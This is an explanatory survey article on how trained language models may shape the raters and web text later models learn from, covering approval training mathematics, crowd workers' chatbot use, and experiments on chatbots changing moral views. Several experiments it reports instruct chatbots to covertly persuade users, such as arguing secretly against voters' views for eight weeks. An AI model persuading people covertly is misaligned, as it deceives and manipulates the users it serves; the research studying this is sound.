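# Feedback loops in which trained models shape the raters and text they later learn from

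## Approval training and the question of circularity

A language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting which piece of text is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models that their developers have trained further to answer questions in ways people approve of. *Against Coercion* (2026), a paper on AI alignment, describes two ways such models acquire values. They absorb regularities in human writing, and developers deliberately instill values through human feedback or written principles.

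People supplied nearly all the judgments and text that early models learned from. Now some raters consult a model while they judge answers, conversations with models can change people's opinions, and models write a growing share of the public web. When a later model learns from people or text that an earlier model changed, the process forms a closed loop. The worry is that values formed this way may only reinforce themselves, with nothing outside the models to correct them. Assessing that worry requires some knowledge of how training works and of an argument that philosophers first made about human morality.

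### From predicting text to earning approval

Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer collects a very large body of text and has the model predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. After each prediction, a training algorithm slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. The procedure does not label any text as right or wrong. A pretrained model can continue an argument for open borders or one against them, and how readily it produces each depends on the training text.

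The developer then usually trains the model to imitate good answers to sample instructions, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Next comes approval training, in which the developer adjusts the model to give answers that raters prefer. A rater reads a prompt and two answers and marks the better one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the target in supervised fine-tuning is a curated answer, while the target in approval training is the ranking of candidate answers. The raters are rarely a cross-section of the public, and *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, lists the narrow pool of raters among the method's limitations. Developers can also use a model as the rater.

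Human comparisons are slow and costly, so the developer fits a second model to them. This reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the answer's score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. If answer A has score r_A and answer B has score r_B, then

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

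Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The gap is 1, so the formula gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 0.73, that a rater will choose A. A gap of 3 gives 0.95 and a gap of 0 gives 0.5. Only the gap matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 0.73. The training algorithm starts from the raters' choices and adjusts the scores to make those choices as probable as possible.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this as inferring a hidden reward function from noisy and possibly heterogeneous preferences. The inferred reward doesn't show how the raters differed. A gap of 1 between the scores for A and B fits a hundred raters who each choose A about 73% of the time, and it fits equally well if 73 of them always choose A and 27 always choose B. The scores are also the same whether raters chose A because it was true, polite or long.

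In the last step the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. To stop the model from drifting into odd text that happens to score well, the developer subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference copy. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, write the objective as average reward minus β times the distance between the new model's probabilities and the reference copy's, where β sets the strength of the penalty. The objective has an exact solution, which Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give in an equivalent form:

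new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(score / β)

If the model starts out equally likely to give A or B and the gap is still 1, training with a β of 1 makes it give A 73 percent of the time, which matches the raters' own split. With a β of 0.5, it gives A 88 percent of the time, so a weak penalty turns a majority among raters into a larger majority among answers. The outcome also depends on the starting model. If β is 1 but the starting model gives A only 20 percent of the time, training raises that to about 40 percent, and the model still usually gives the answer that most raters like less. Some newer methods, the best known being direct preference optimization, train directly on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but they are derived from the same mathematics.

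### Which stage sets a model's values

Recent experiments mostly suggest that a model gets its values in the stages of training before approval training.

Bhatia and colleagues asked Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models 550 value-laden questions on eleven topics at many points during training, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing. Supervised fine-tuning changed the answers substantially and early, even on datasets that were not meant to teach values. When they fine-tuned a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of the run. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers, instead made the model more supportive of immigration.

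Approval training on two popular preference datasets then changed the models' stances only a little. Bhatia and colleagues call the shifts minimal, which seems to understate some of their figures. On climate change, two of the three methods they compared raised support by 0.20 and 0.27. But they give a convincing explanation for the generally small effect, which is that the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets mostly differ in style and length and take much the same stance. When they built pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it, direct preference optimization shifted the models' stances substantially. The older method with a separate reward model barely moved them, probably because of its penalty for drifting from the starting model.

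*SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reports a similar result at a larger scale. The team applied only supervised fine-tuning to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The resulting models behaved very similarly to the finished ones on tests of refusals, cheating at a programming task and choices in alignment dilemmas. The team warns against assuming the same of other model families, and the tests concern safety behavior more than values in general.

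Pretraining also affects approval training through the reward model, which developers build from a pretrained language model. Christian and colleagues compared ten leading reward models, some based on Google's Gemma and some on Meta's Llama, by having them score every word in their vocabularies as a reply to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships higher, such as "love" and "friends", while the Llama-based models favored words about individual achievement and freedom. To test whether the raters' data could explain this, the group trained its own reward models from both bases on identical comparisons. The difference narrowed for about the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. Roughly 100,000 comparisons brought Gemma and Llama close together, but in an exploratory test with a third base model, Qwen,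 the same number did not close the gap. Reward model scores are meant to represent human preferences, but they also reflect some of the leanings of the pretraining text.

Approval training can still have effects, including harmful ones, when the comparisons carry opinions. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used survey questions on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, give different majority answers. The researchers built training sets in which one group's answers made up anything from 0 to 100 percent of the examples, and ran five sequences of fine-tuning and preference training on them. On questions the training covered, models from every sequence sided with the better-represented group at a rate higher than its share of the data. The effect was weaker when models reasoned before answering. A second round of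 supervised fine-tuning on balanced data removed the lean toward one group, but direct preference optimization on the same balanced data left it mostly in place.

The experiments that track opinions directly use fairly small open models and judge a model's values by the stances it expresses, a convenient but perhaps shallow measure. Still, they change the question about circularity, because if demonstrations and pretraining text shape much of a model's values, then model-written text may matter as much as raters who rely on models.

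### The evolutionary debunking argument

A debunking argument holds that a belief loses its support because what caused it has no connection with whether it is true. The best-known examples in ethics start from evolution. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, and Richard Joyce, in the book *The Evolution of Morality* from the same year, gave the versions that most later discussion takes as its starting point. Stripped down, the reasoning has three premises:

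1. Natural selection strongly shaped people's moral judgments, because making those judgments helped their ancestors to survive and reproduce.
2. Selection would have favored the same judgments whether or not they were true.
3. If a process would have produced a belief whether or not it was true, then the fact that people hold the belief is no reason to think it true.

It follows that people's moral convictions are, by themselves, no reason to think that morality is as they take it to be.

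Street supports the first premise with judgments that recur across cultures: that one's own survival matters, that one owes more to one's children than to strangers, and that people who help us deserve help in return. A creature with the opposite judgments would, in Street's words, "run itself off cliffs". Selection influenced these judgments indirectly, by acting on unreflective tendencies that people share with other animals. Those tendencies then shaped what people came to believe on reflection.

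The argument depends heavily on its second premise. Without it, the same reasoning would count against arithmetic, as a Harvard lecture handout, *The Evolutionary Argument for Nihilism* (2022), shows. Evolution presumably favored mathematical judgment because it was useful, yet nobody infers that arithmetic has nothing to do with truth. The argument therefore has to consider why a judgment was useful. Sinclair's *Belief Pills and the Possibility of Moral Epistemology* contrasts moral judgments with beliefs about boulders, which helped people because the boulders were there. Beliefs about boulders track their objects, meaning that they would have been different had the boulders been elsewhere. Street argues that moral judgments helped by linking a situation to a useful response, much as a reflex pulls a hand off a hot surface. The judgment that one should repay a favor leads people to repay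 favors, and they benefit from cooperating. This explains why the judgment was useful without referring to any moral truth.

Joyce supports the third premise with an imaginary pill. Someone who believes that Napoleon lost at Waterloo learns that the belief came from a pill that causes people to believe it. This discovery removes the grounds for holding the belief, though it doesn't show that the belief is false. Joyce concludes that moral beliefs are in the same position. Street finds such sweeping skepticism implausible and instead rejects moral realism, the view that some truths about value hold independently of everyone's attitudes. Philosophers have contested every step, and their replies matter for AI too.

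Street also argues that careful reflection could not correct what selection distorted. People can test a value judgment only against other value judgments, and if selection distorted all of them, the ones used for testing are distorted too. A language model that checks its drafts against principles it learned in training seems to face a similar difficulty.

### Approval in place of survival

The same argument applies to AI when rater approval takes the place of reproductive success. Training shapes the values a model expresses because raters prefer answers that express them. If raters would have preferred the same answers whether or not the values were sound, the model's expressing them is no evidence that they are sound. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) argues that where human judgment helps decide which AI systems reproduce, appearing useful to humans becomes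 a selected trait. The paper models programs that design their successors, so it supports the analogy only in a general way. Heylighen (2026) offers a closer parallel from biology in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, which describes values as stand-ins for natural selection. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. A reward model stands in for raters in a similar way. Heylighen stresses, however, that an organism's values serve its own survival, while a language model has no such drive and absorbs its values from human writing.

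The second premise is also weaker here than in the original argument, because natural selection involves no moral judgment, while a rater is trying to judge which answer is better. If a rater would have marked an answer down for being cruel, the rating carries some information about cruelty. Whether the argument works for models therefore depends on where the raters' judgments come from. This matters even if moral realism is false, because human judgment formed without a model's help would be something independent for a model's values to track.

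Street compares a mind shaped by evolution to a boat bound for Bermuda that lets the wind and tides set its course. The wind has no connection to the destination, but it is also unaffected by the boat. The debunking argument likewise treats the selecting environment as independent of what it selects. That is a simplification even for biology, where species sometimes alter the conditions that select them, and a much larger one for language models. WildChat consists of people's conversations with an earlier model, GPT-3.5, and Bhatia and colleagues think the neutrality their models learned from it was probably GPT-3.5's own. They also note that developers often use models to write the answers in preference datasets and reward models to score them.

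A model can pass its leanings to another model even through training material that contains no opinions. Liu and colleagues had models with known political, educational or religious leanings answer 5,000 questions from each of three sets, one of which was grade-school mathematics. They then trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models came to lean the same way as their teacher models on the opinion questions.

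If earlier models have helped shape the raters and text that later models learn from, the later models might lose an outside check. The effect might also be small if people keep correcting what they read. Discussions of the subject often conclude from the existence of a loop that its values no longer depend on anything outside it, which conflates four claims that need different evidence.

1. Models influence people or text. A researcher can establish this by comparing people who talked with a model against people who did not, or web pages from before and after chatbots became common. No later model has to exist for the claim to be true.
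2. Later models learn from what earlier models influenced. Here the evidence has to follow the altered judgments or text into training and find an effect on the model that comes out. Influence that developers filter from their data does not count.
3. The loop amplifies leans. Such a loop is self-reinforcing: a small initial lean grows with each round. Suppose a lean starts at 10 percentage points. If each round passes on 80 percent of it, about 3 points remain after five rounds, and if each round passes on 120 percent, it reaches about 25. Influence and learning are present at either rate. The amplification that Liu and colleagues measured happened within a single course of training on opinion mixtures that they had fixed themselves, so it leaves open what happens once people respond to the model and supply the next mixture.
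4. The resulting values track nothing independent. Growth alone does not establish this, since a lean might grow because people keep checking it and finding it right, and a lean that never grows might have had no outside check for generations. The test is whether the values would have come out differently had the independent input been different, meaning the data and feedback that earlier models have not influenced.

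Evidence for one of these four claims can leave the other three unsettled, so it matters which claims each of the eight cases below supports.

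## Human raters who consult language models

Researchers and AI developers get many of their human judgments from crowdsourcing platforms, websites that pay people small sums for short tasks such as answering a survey or labeling text. The workers use their own computers, usually unsupervised, so they can easily paste a question into a chatbot and submit its answer. The buyer then believes that a person made the judgment, unlike a developer who openly uses a model as a judge.

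### How often paid workers use models

An early estimate of how often crowd workers use language models came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, for years one of the most widely used platforms. Around June 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid 44 workers a dollar per summary to condense abstracts from a medical journal. They trained a classifier on summaries that people had written before ChatGPT existed and on others that ChatGPT wrote. It flagged 21 of 46 new summaries (46 percent) when they counted every text it rated more likely than not to be synthetic, and 15 (33 percent) when they required near certainty. Keystroke logs supported the result, since the classifier flagged none of the five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything. But the sample was small, and the confidence intervals run from 20 to 61 percent.

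The same group repeated the task about a month later on Prolific, a platform that caters to academic research. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2025) estimates that about a third of the 161 workers used a model. The group had chosen summarizing because it is tedious for people and easy for models, so the estimate is a poor guide to model use in other work.

*A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) used a more typical task, a short survey about drones and privacy that 250 people took in July and August 2025. Xu and Malkin flagged respondents who copied survey text and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, who pasted something for every open question, or who admitted using a model. In the basic version of the survey, they flagged 8 percent of 50 people on Prolific and 84 percent of 49 on Mechanical Turk. They could not confirm individual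 cases, but the flagged respondents answered differently. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of 46 flagged respondents named a scientist, most often Alan Turing, compared with only one person among all the others. Some of those flagged on Mechanical Turk may have been coordinated accounts rather than ordinary workers using a chatbot, since 41 percent of participants there had closely related internet addresses.

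Amazon has since closed Mechanical Turk permanently. It set September 30, 2026 as the closing date and gave no specific reason, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026). The highest published rates therefore come from a market that no longer exists, though some of its workers have presumably moved to other platforms.

All these estimates rely on traces of model use in the answers or keystrokes. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, observed model use more directly. They obtained the ChatGPT histories and Prolific records of 408 workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly, matched the two by time, and had a model classify the overlapping exchanges. Of 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026, ChatGPT had supplied or materially contributed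 to an answer in 7,100, or 1 percent, and the rate did not detectably rise over the period.

The gap between 1 percent and a third probably has two main causes. First, the earlier studies used a task that invites model use, while Sehgal and colleagues covered everything their workers did, across more than 127,000 studies. Second, the figure depends on whether workers or submissions are counted. Of the 408 workers, 68 percent had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, so counting everyone who has ever used it gives a high figure even when very little of the data is affected. Only 21 workers accounted for 64 percent of the assisted submissions.

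The 1 percent figure could be too low. Three-quarters of the workers also used other chatbots, whose histories the researchers did not collect, and people who rely heavily on models for paid work may be less willing to share their logs. The figure could also be too high for Prolific as a whole, because everyone in the sample was a regular ChatGPT user. The rate may be higher at other suppliers. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a Prolific-funded study in which a detector flagged under 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies but around 16 percent of 400 responses from a thirteenth.

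### When raters see a model's suggestions

Some buyers show raters a model's suggested label because they assume that checking it takes less time than choosing one from scratch, and that a human check keeps the result reliable. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested these assumptions in a preregistered experiment, meaning they recorded their hypotheses in advance.

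Schroeder and colleagues mainly used 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about health and vaccination during the Covid pandemic, along with 20 labels that community workers had devised for them, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism". Five Prolific workers independently ticked the labels that applied to each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. One group of annotators worked unaided. A second saw a line of tags suggested by GPT-4 below the excerpt, and a third saw the same line with a note that the tags came from AI. For a fourth group, the interface had already highlighted GPT-4's choices. The researchers also ran the text suggestions with Llama 3.1 and with conversations from Boston. In all, 410 annotators, each in one condition, made more than 7,000 annotations.

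The annotators took most of the suggestions. Without help, a majority of them chose about 40 percent of the labels GPT-4 had proposed for an excerpt. With help, a majority chose 81 to 87 percent, depending on how the suggestions appeared. Unanimous agreement with GPT-4's labels rose from 8 percent to 38 percent when the interface highlighted them in advance. Annotators who saw the suggestions took longer, averaging 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt compared with 54 for the unaided group, although part of the increase may come from an extra question about the quality of the suggestions. They also reported more confidence in their answers. They failed simple comprehension checks about as often as the unaided group, so they were apparently still reading.

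The suggestions also changed what the data seemed to show about the speakers. By majority vote, unaided raters found 4 excerpts in which someone cited data as a reason for a vaccine decision. Raters who had seen GPT-4's tags as text found 19, which moved data from the rarest personal motivation to a tie for the second most common.

Labels produced this way make the model look more accurate than it is. To grade a model, researchers usually compare its labels with people's and compute an F1 score. This combines precision, the share of the model's labels that people also gave, with recall, the share of people's labels that the model also gave:

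F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose that unaided raters apply the label "trust" to excerpts 1, 2, 3 and 4, while a model applies it to 3, 4, 5 and 6. They share two excerpts, so the model's precision and recall are both 2/4 and its F1 is 0.5. Now suppose the raters see the model's labels first. They accept its labels for excerpts 5 and 6 because those excerpts are debatable, and they miss excerpt 2 because nothing drew their attention to it. The raters' list is now 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6, so the model's precision rises to 4/4, its recall to 4/5 and its F1 to 0.89, although its labels are unchanged.

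In the experiment, GPT-4's average F1 rose from 0.47 against the unaided labels to 0.79 against the labels its own suggestions had influenced, and Llama's likewise rose from 0.44 to 0.79. GPT-4's score rose most, from 0.20 to 0.76, on a label for health education and support from community organizations.

The annotators may have been right to accept the suggestions. The labels have no independent answer key, unaided annotators agreed with one another only weakly to moderately, and GPT-4 may have pointed out things they had missed. But the influenced labels can no longer be used to tell whether the suggestions were right. Checking against a second model wouldn't settle it either, because the two models' labels would partly agree whether or not they were right. When Schroeder and colleagues graded Llama's labels against GPT-4's, the score was 0.62, so the two models agreed with each other more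 than either agreed with unaided people.

Specialists may be harder to sway than crowd workers. In *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that experts adopted 60 percent of the items a model had extracted from texts and spent 25 percent less time on the extraction. The comparison with Schroeder and colleagues' crowd workers is loose, however, because extracting items from texts differs a good deal from judging themes in a conversation.

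### Preference comparisons

Schroeder and colleagues give strong evidence that a model can change raters' judgments, but they did not train a later model on the changed labels. Their task also differs from the paired comparisons that approval training depends on. No one appears to have published a measurement of how often the people who rate outputs for a leading laboratory's models consult a chatbot on their own initiative.

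The closest direct evidence comes from the ChatGPT histories. Of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found, 53 percent involved a choice, a rating or another answer in a fixed format, and 55 percent involved something subjective or personal, such as an attitude or an evaluation. Workers evidently do ask models for the kind of judgment that a preference comparison requires.

Some builders of preference data deliberately use models to help make the judgments. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a method for producing preference data at scale, compares several approaches. People working without models reached agreement rates of 81 and 76 percent on the paper's two measures, a model alone reached 75 and 63, and a model with human curation reached 87 and 77. Adding retrieved examples raised the rates for the model with human curation to 93 and 84. The paper attributes the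 advantage over unaided people largely to objective tasks, such as checking mathematics or code, where a model with tools can verify the answer. The help plausibly makes ratings on such tasks more accurate. Answers to questions of value can't be verified in a comparable way, so a model's suggestion may simply pull raters toward its view.

We can use the formulas for approval training to estimate roughly how much secret copying would matter. Suppose raters on their own split evenly between answers A and B, while a popular chatbot always picks A. If raters copy the chatbot in 1 percent of comparisons, A wins 50.5 percent of the time and the reward model learns a score gap of 0.02. If the starting model gives A and B equally often and the penalty strength β is 0.5, training raises the frequency of A only to 51 percent. If raters copy the chatbot in 30 percent of comparisons, A wins 65 percent,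 the gap is 0.62, and the trained model gives A 78 percent of the time.

By this arithmetic, raters who copied at the average rate on Prolific would hardly affect a model, but they would affect it substantially if they copied as often as workers in the 2023 summarizing studies. The average may mislead in a small project, where two or three of the heaviest users of language models could contaminate much of the data. Suggestions that a developer builds into the rating screen could reach every comparison, so they probably matter more than raters' secret use of language models.

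Buyers also can't be counted on to remove model-assisted data before using it. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected free-text answers from crowd workers. Of those 100, 38 had collected answers to train machine-learning models and 58 to evaluate model outputs. Forty-four had noticed model-written answers in their data. Of these 44, 57 percent excluded at least some of the model-written answers, 27 percent kept them with a label, and 14 percent kept them without special treatment. The respondents were mostly academics, and commercial suppliers may be stricter or laxer.

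### Discouraging and detecting model use

The simplest measure is to ask workers not to use a model. In their second Prolific experiment, Veselovsky and colleagues combined requests with technical hurdles for 720 workers summarizing abstracts. Asking directly and showing the abstract as an image, which prevents copying, cut estimated model use from 27.6 to 15.9 percent. Asking people to use their own words had little effect. The direct request also led workers to keep fewer of the abstract's key terms in their summaries.

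Xu and Malkin asked one group on Prolific to agree to work without AI, and flagged none of its 50 members for using it, compared with 8 percent in the basic version. This difference of four people is too small to rule out chance. On Mechanical Turk, they disabled copying and pasting. Their estimate of model use dropped to at least 27.5 percent, but 29 percent of the responses were now nearly worthless, such as "yes" in reply to an open question. Some respondents seem to have switched off the page's restrictions.

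Asking workers afterwards whether they used a model misses most of those who did. Veselovsky and colleagues identified 31 workers whose behavior strongly suggested they had used one, and only 11 admitted it. Workers also have little reason to worry about being caught. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, researchers approved and paid for 99.6 percent of the assisted submissions, almost exactly the rate for unassisted ones. Sixty of the assisted submissions were for tasks whose instructions explicitly prohibited AI, and the researchers paid for all of them.

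Software that detects model-written text works best on the simplest uses of a model. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) took three surveys from before 2020 and had models produce additional answers. They scored each detector by the probability that it rates a randomly chosen AI response as more likely to be AI-written than a randomly chosen human one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When a model wrote answers from the question alone, the best detector for each survey scored between 0.81 and 0.93. When a model polished a person's own answer, no detector scored above 0.74. When a model imitated a particular respondent through the whole survey, the best existing detectors averaged 0.61.

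Wang and colleagues raised this last figure to 0.75 by looking at each respondent's answers together. The imitations were more uniform and complete than the answers of real people, who leave optional questions blank and mix one-word replies with long ones. But when the method was set to wrongly flag 5 percent of real people, it caught only 28 percent of the imitations, so it is a weak basis for refusing someone's pay.

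A preference comparison records only a choice of A or B, so there is no text to examine. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, proposed a method that instead relies on agreement between workers. The data's buyer has a model answer the same questions and groups them by the model's answer. In a group of 100 comparisons where the model preferred A, two people who actually read them will tend to prefer B in some of the same places, because they notice the same faults in A. Their answers will therefore agree more often on the same question than when one person's answer to one question is paired with the other's answer to a different question. The worker's score is the difference between these two rates of agreement. A worker who copies the model picks A all 100 times, so both rates are the same and the score is about zero.

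Zhang and colleagues tested the method on two sets of subjective labels with simulated cheaters, and it was the most robust of the methods they compared. It works when workers copy some answers outright and the buyer's model resembles the one they copy. It is much less dependable when a worker forms an opinion first and then decides, case by case, whether to defer to the model. Because it is designed to detect copying, it cannot show whether earlier conversations with a model shaped the opinions of a rater who now works alone.

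## Experiments in which conversations with models changed moral judgments

People who are paid to rate answers also use chatbots outside work. Even a rater who works unaided may have discussed a family quarrel or a ballot measure with a model the night before. How much this matters depends on how much such conversations change people's judgments and how long the change lasts. Several experiments from 2026 provide evidence on both.

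### Dilemmas discussed with a rule-based or an outcome-based model

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, built two chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-4o. They instructed one to reason from deontology, which judges acts by whether they break moral rules, and the other from utilitarianism, which judges acts by their overall consequences. In their first study, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, each person discussed the same dilemmas with one of the two chatbots, assigned at random, and judged each dilemma again after discussing it. Participants averaged about 49 exchanges with the chatbot. Two weeks after the discussions, they judged the dilemmas alone once more.

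A verdict on whether a harmful act is appropriate doesn't reveal the reasoning behind it. The researchers therefore used process dissociation, a method for separating two moral inclinations that Conway and Gawronski applied to dilemmas in 2013. In ten of the dilemmas, the harmful act brings a large overall benefit, so rules count against it and outcomes count in its favor. In the other ten, a similar act brings too little benefit, so both count against it. The method assumes that a person judges by outcomes with probability U and, failing that, rejects the act on principle with probability D. If R_small and R_large are the shares of acts the person rejects when the benefit is small and when it is large, then

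R_small = U + (1 − U) × D

R_large = (1 − U) × D

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives U = R_small − R_large, and D = R_large / (1 − U). Someone who rejects nine of the ten small-benefit acts and five of the ten large-benefit acts has a U of 0.4 and a D of 0.83. If this person later rejects one more act of each kind, U stays at 0.4 and D rises to 1. D therefore measures a person's general unwillingness to do harm, and U measures how much the size of the benefit affects their judgments.

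Each chatbot strengthened the inclination it argued from. Right after the discussions, the group with the rule-based chatbot scored higher on D (d = 0.90), and the group with the outcome-based chatbot scored higher on U (d = 0.98). The statistic d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people vary. With a d of 0.90, the average member of the higher group scores above roughly 82 percent of the lower group. Two weeks later, the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73. Lyu and colleagues describe this as slight decay, which understates declines of 41 and 26 percent. Still, more than half of each gap remained two weeks after a single session.

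This first study had no group that skipped the chatbot, so the difference between the two groups is a more reliable figure than either group's change over time. Everyone judged the same 20 dilemmas three times, so some people may have repeated verdicts they remembered giving after talking with the chatbot. Of the 160 people recruited, 34 did not finish all three rounds.

A second study, of 274 Americans, added a group that judged the dilemmas unaided. Compared with this group, people who talked with the rule-based chatbot scored higher on D (d = 0.77) and lower on U (d = 0.75). The outcome-based chatbot raised U (d = 0.67) and had little effect on D. All participants then rated 11 proposed policies they had not discussed with the chatbot, including abortion rights, mandatory vaccination and the torture of terrorists under interrogation.

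To estimate whether the dilemmas had affected views on policy, the researchers multiplied the chatbot's effect on each inclination by the association between that inclination and the policy ratings. By this measure, the rule-based chatbot reduced agreement with 10 of the 11 policies and willingness to vote for all 11. The largest reduction in agreement was about half a point on a seven-point scale, for abortion rights. The outcome-based chatbot had no detectable effect by this measure. Because the policies appeal to different political camps, the rule-based chatbot seems to have made people warier of new policies in general rather than moving them left or right. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people who think in terms of rules prefer leaving things alone to endorsing a change that might violate a value.

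The policy result would matter a great deal for raters, who seldom judge the question they last discussed with a chatbot. But it is weaker evidence than the dilemma result. The researchers randomly assigned chatbots but not moral inclinations, so people who strongly reject harm may dislike these policies for reasons unrelated to the conversation. Participants also rated the policies in the same session as the conversation, so nobody knows whether this carryover lasts.

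### Five-minute conversations about everyday wrongs

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, used much shorter conversations about milder wrongs. They recruited 53 people at the University of Hong Kong, with an average age of 23. Each person rated eight scenarios, such as a teacher hitting a sleeping student's hand with a ruler, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After each rating, the person talked with a chatbot for five minutes. In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot discussed the scenario and tried to shift the rating without revealing that aim. In the other four, it chatted about something neutral, such as whether the person preferred dogs or cats. Participants rated each scenario again right after the conversation, and 47 of them rated the scenarios a third time about two weeks later.

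The chatbot was instructed to lower any rating above 5 and raise any rating below 5. Ratings that began high fell from an average of 7.48 to 6.98 after the conversation and were at 6.81 two weeks later. Among the 26 people in the analysis of low ratings, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67.

Teng and colleagues conclude that the effect grew stronger over the two weeks, but their data support this only weakly, because the additional movement after the conversation was not statistically significant in either direction. The design is also a problem because the chatbot always pushed ratings toward the middle of the scale, and unusually high or low ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people answer a second time (regression to the mean).

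The researchers checked for this drift in the scenarios that the chatbot had not discussed. They found none over the five minutes of conversation, so drift does not explain the immediate effect. But over the following two weeks, ratings fell significantly for the undiscussed scenarios that people had rated high, while ratings for the discussed ones stayed about level. The researchers interpreted this as a sign that the persuasion had lasted. However, the same changes narrowed the difference between discussed and undiscussed scenarios, which is hard to reconcile with a growing effect.

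The influence was also narrow. Participants' ratings of how much punishment each wrongdoer deserved shifted slightly overall right after the conversation, but that shift had disappeared two weeks later. Participants found the persuasive chatbot about as likable and convincing as the neutral one. The researchers infer that people didn't notice the attempt to influence them, although they never asked participants directly whether the chatbot had tried to.

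### A neutral thinking partner

Most people who discuss a dilemma with a chatbot use an ordinary commercial model that nobody has told to change their minds. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested whether such a model still affects people's values. Their 200 American participants worked through three real dilemmas from Reddit, each involving a conflict between a person's own interests and obligations to others. One poster, for example, had to choose between a better job in another city and staying where a partner wanted to live. For each dilemma, participants wrote advice to the poster and then completed part of a standard questionnaire about their own values.

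Only the second dilemma involved AI. Three groups of 50 discussed it for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions to help people reason without recommending anything or advocating any value. A fourth group of 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.

The questionnaire describes imaginary people, and participants rate from 1 to 6 how much each one resembles them. From the answers the researchers calculated a score for personal focus:

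personal focus = (4 × openness to change + 3 × self-enhancement) / 7 − (conservation + self-transcendence) / 2

Self-enhancement covers values such as achievement and power, conservation covers security and tradition, and self-transcendence covers concern for others. The weights of 4 and 3 are the numbers of questions used to measure the two personal values. A score of zero means someone gives personal and social values equal importance.

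Personal focus rose by 0.43 points with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini compared with the people who only read the summary (d = 0.51, 0.46 and 0.37). Nearly all of the change came from self-enhancement. By the end of the third dilemma, minutes later, the differences had shrunk to between −0.06 and 0.08, and none was statistically significant. They shrank mainly because the chatbot groups' scores fell back, and partly because the comparison group's score kept rising.

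All three models moved participants in the same direction, but the participants did not become more alike in how they ranked their values. The advice they gave borrowed words and ideas from their own conversations but did not become more similar across participants. By the end, people who had talked with a model were more alike only in how sharply they put some values above others.

Rahman and colleagues suspect that the shared direction reflects the priorities of wealthy Western societies, which earlier audits had found in the output of commercial models, but their experiment didn't test this. The conversations also took nearly four minutes longer than reading the summary, and the extra time spent thinking about a conflict between oneself and others might have produced some of the shift by itself.

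### Covert argument during everyday use

People in laboratory experiments discuss the disputed question because the researchers ask them to, whereas in ordinary use they mostly talk about other things. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot service and had 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota use it for four weeks. They then secretly changed its instructions for 1,422 of these people so that, for eight weeks, it argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone without conditions. The chatbot argued only when a conversation offered a natural opening, at most once per conversation and in a sentence or two. The others kept the unmodified chatbot, and 632 of them had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income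 at the end.

Eight weeks of covert argument shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point (confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7) on a question about paying every adult citizen $1,500 a month. One open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

The covert effect was small partly because many people never received the argument. The researchers had chosen basic income because it comes up naturally in talk about jobs and money, and halfway through they added a news story and suggested topics to create more openings. Even so, the subject never came up for 40 percent of the covert group. But the effect was also small among people who did receive at least one argument against their view, at an estimated 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

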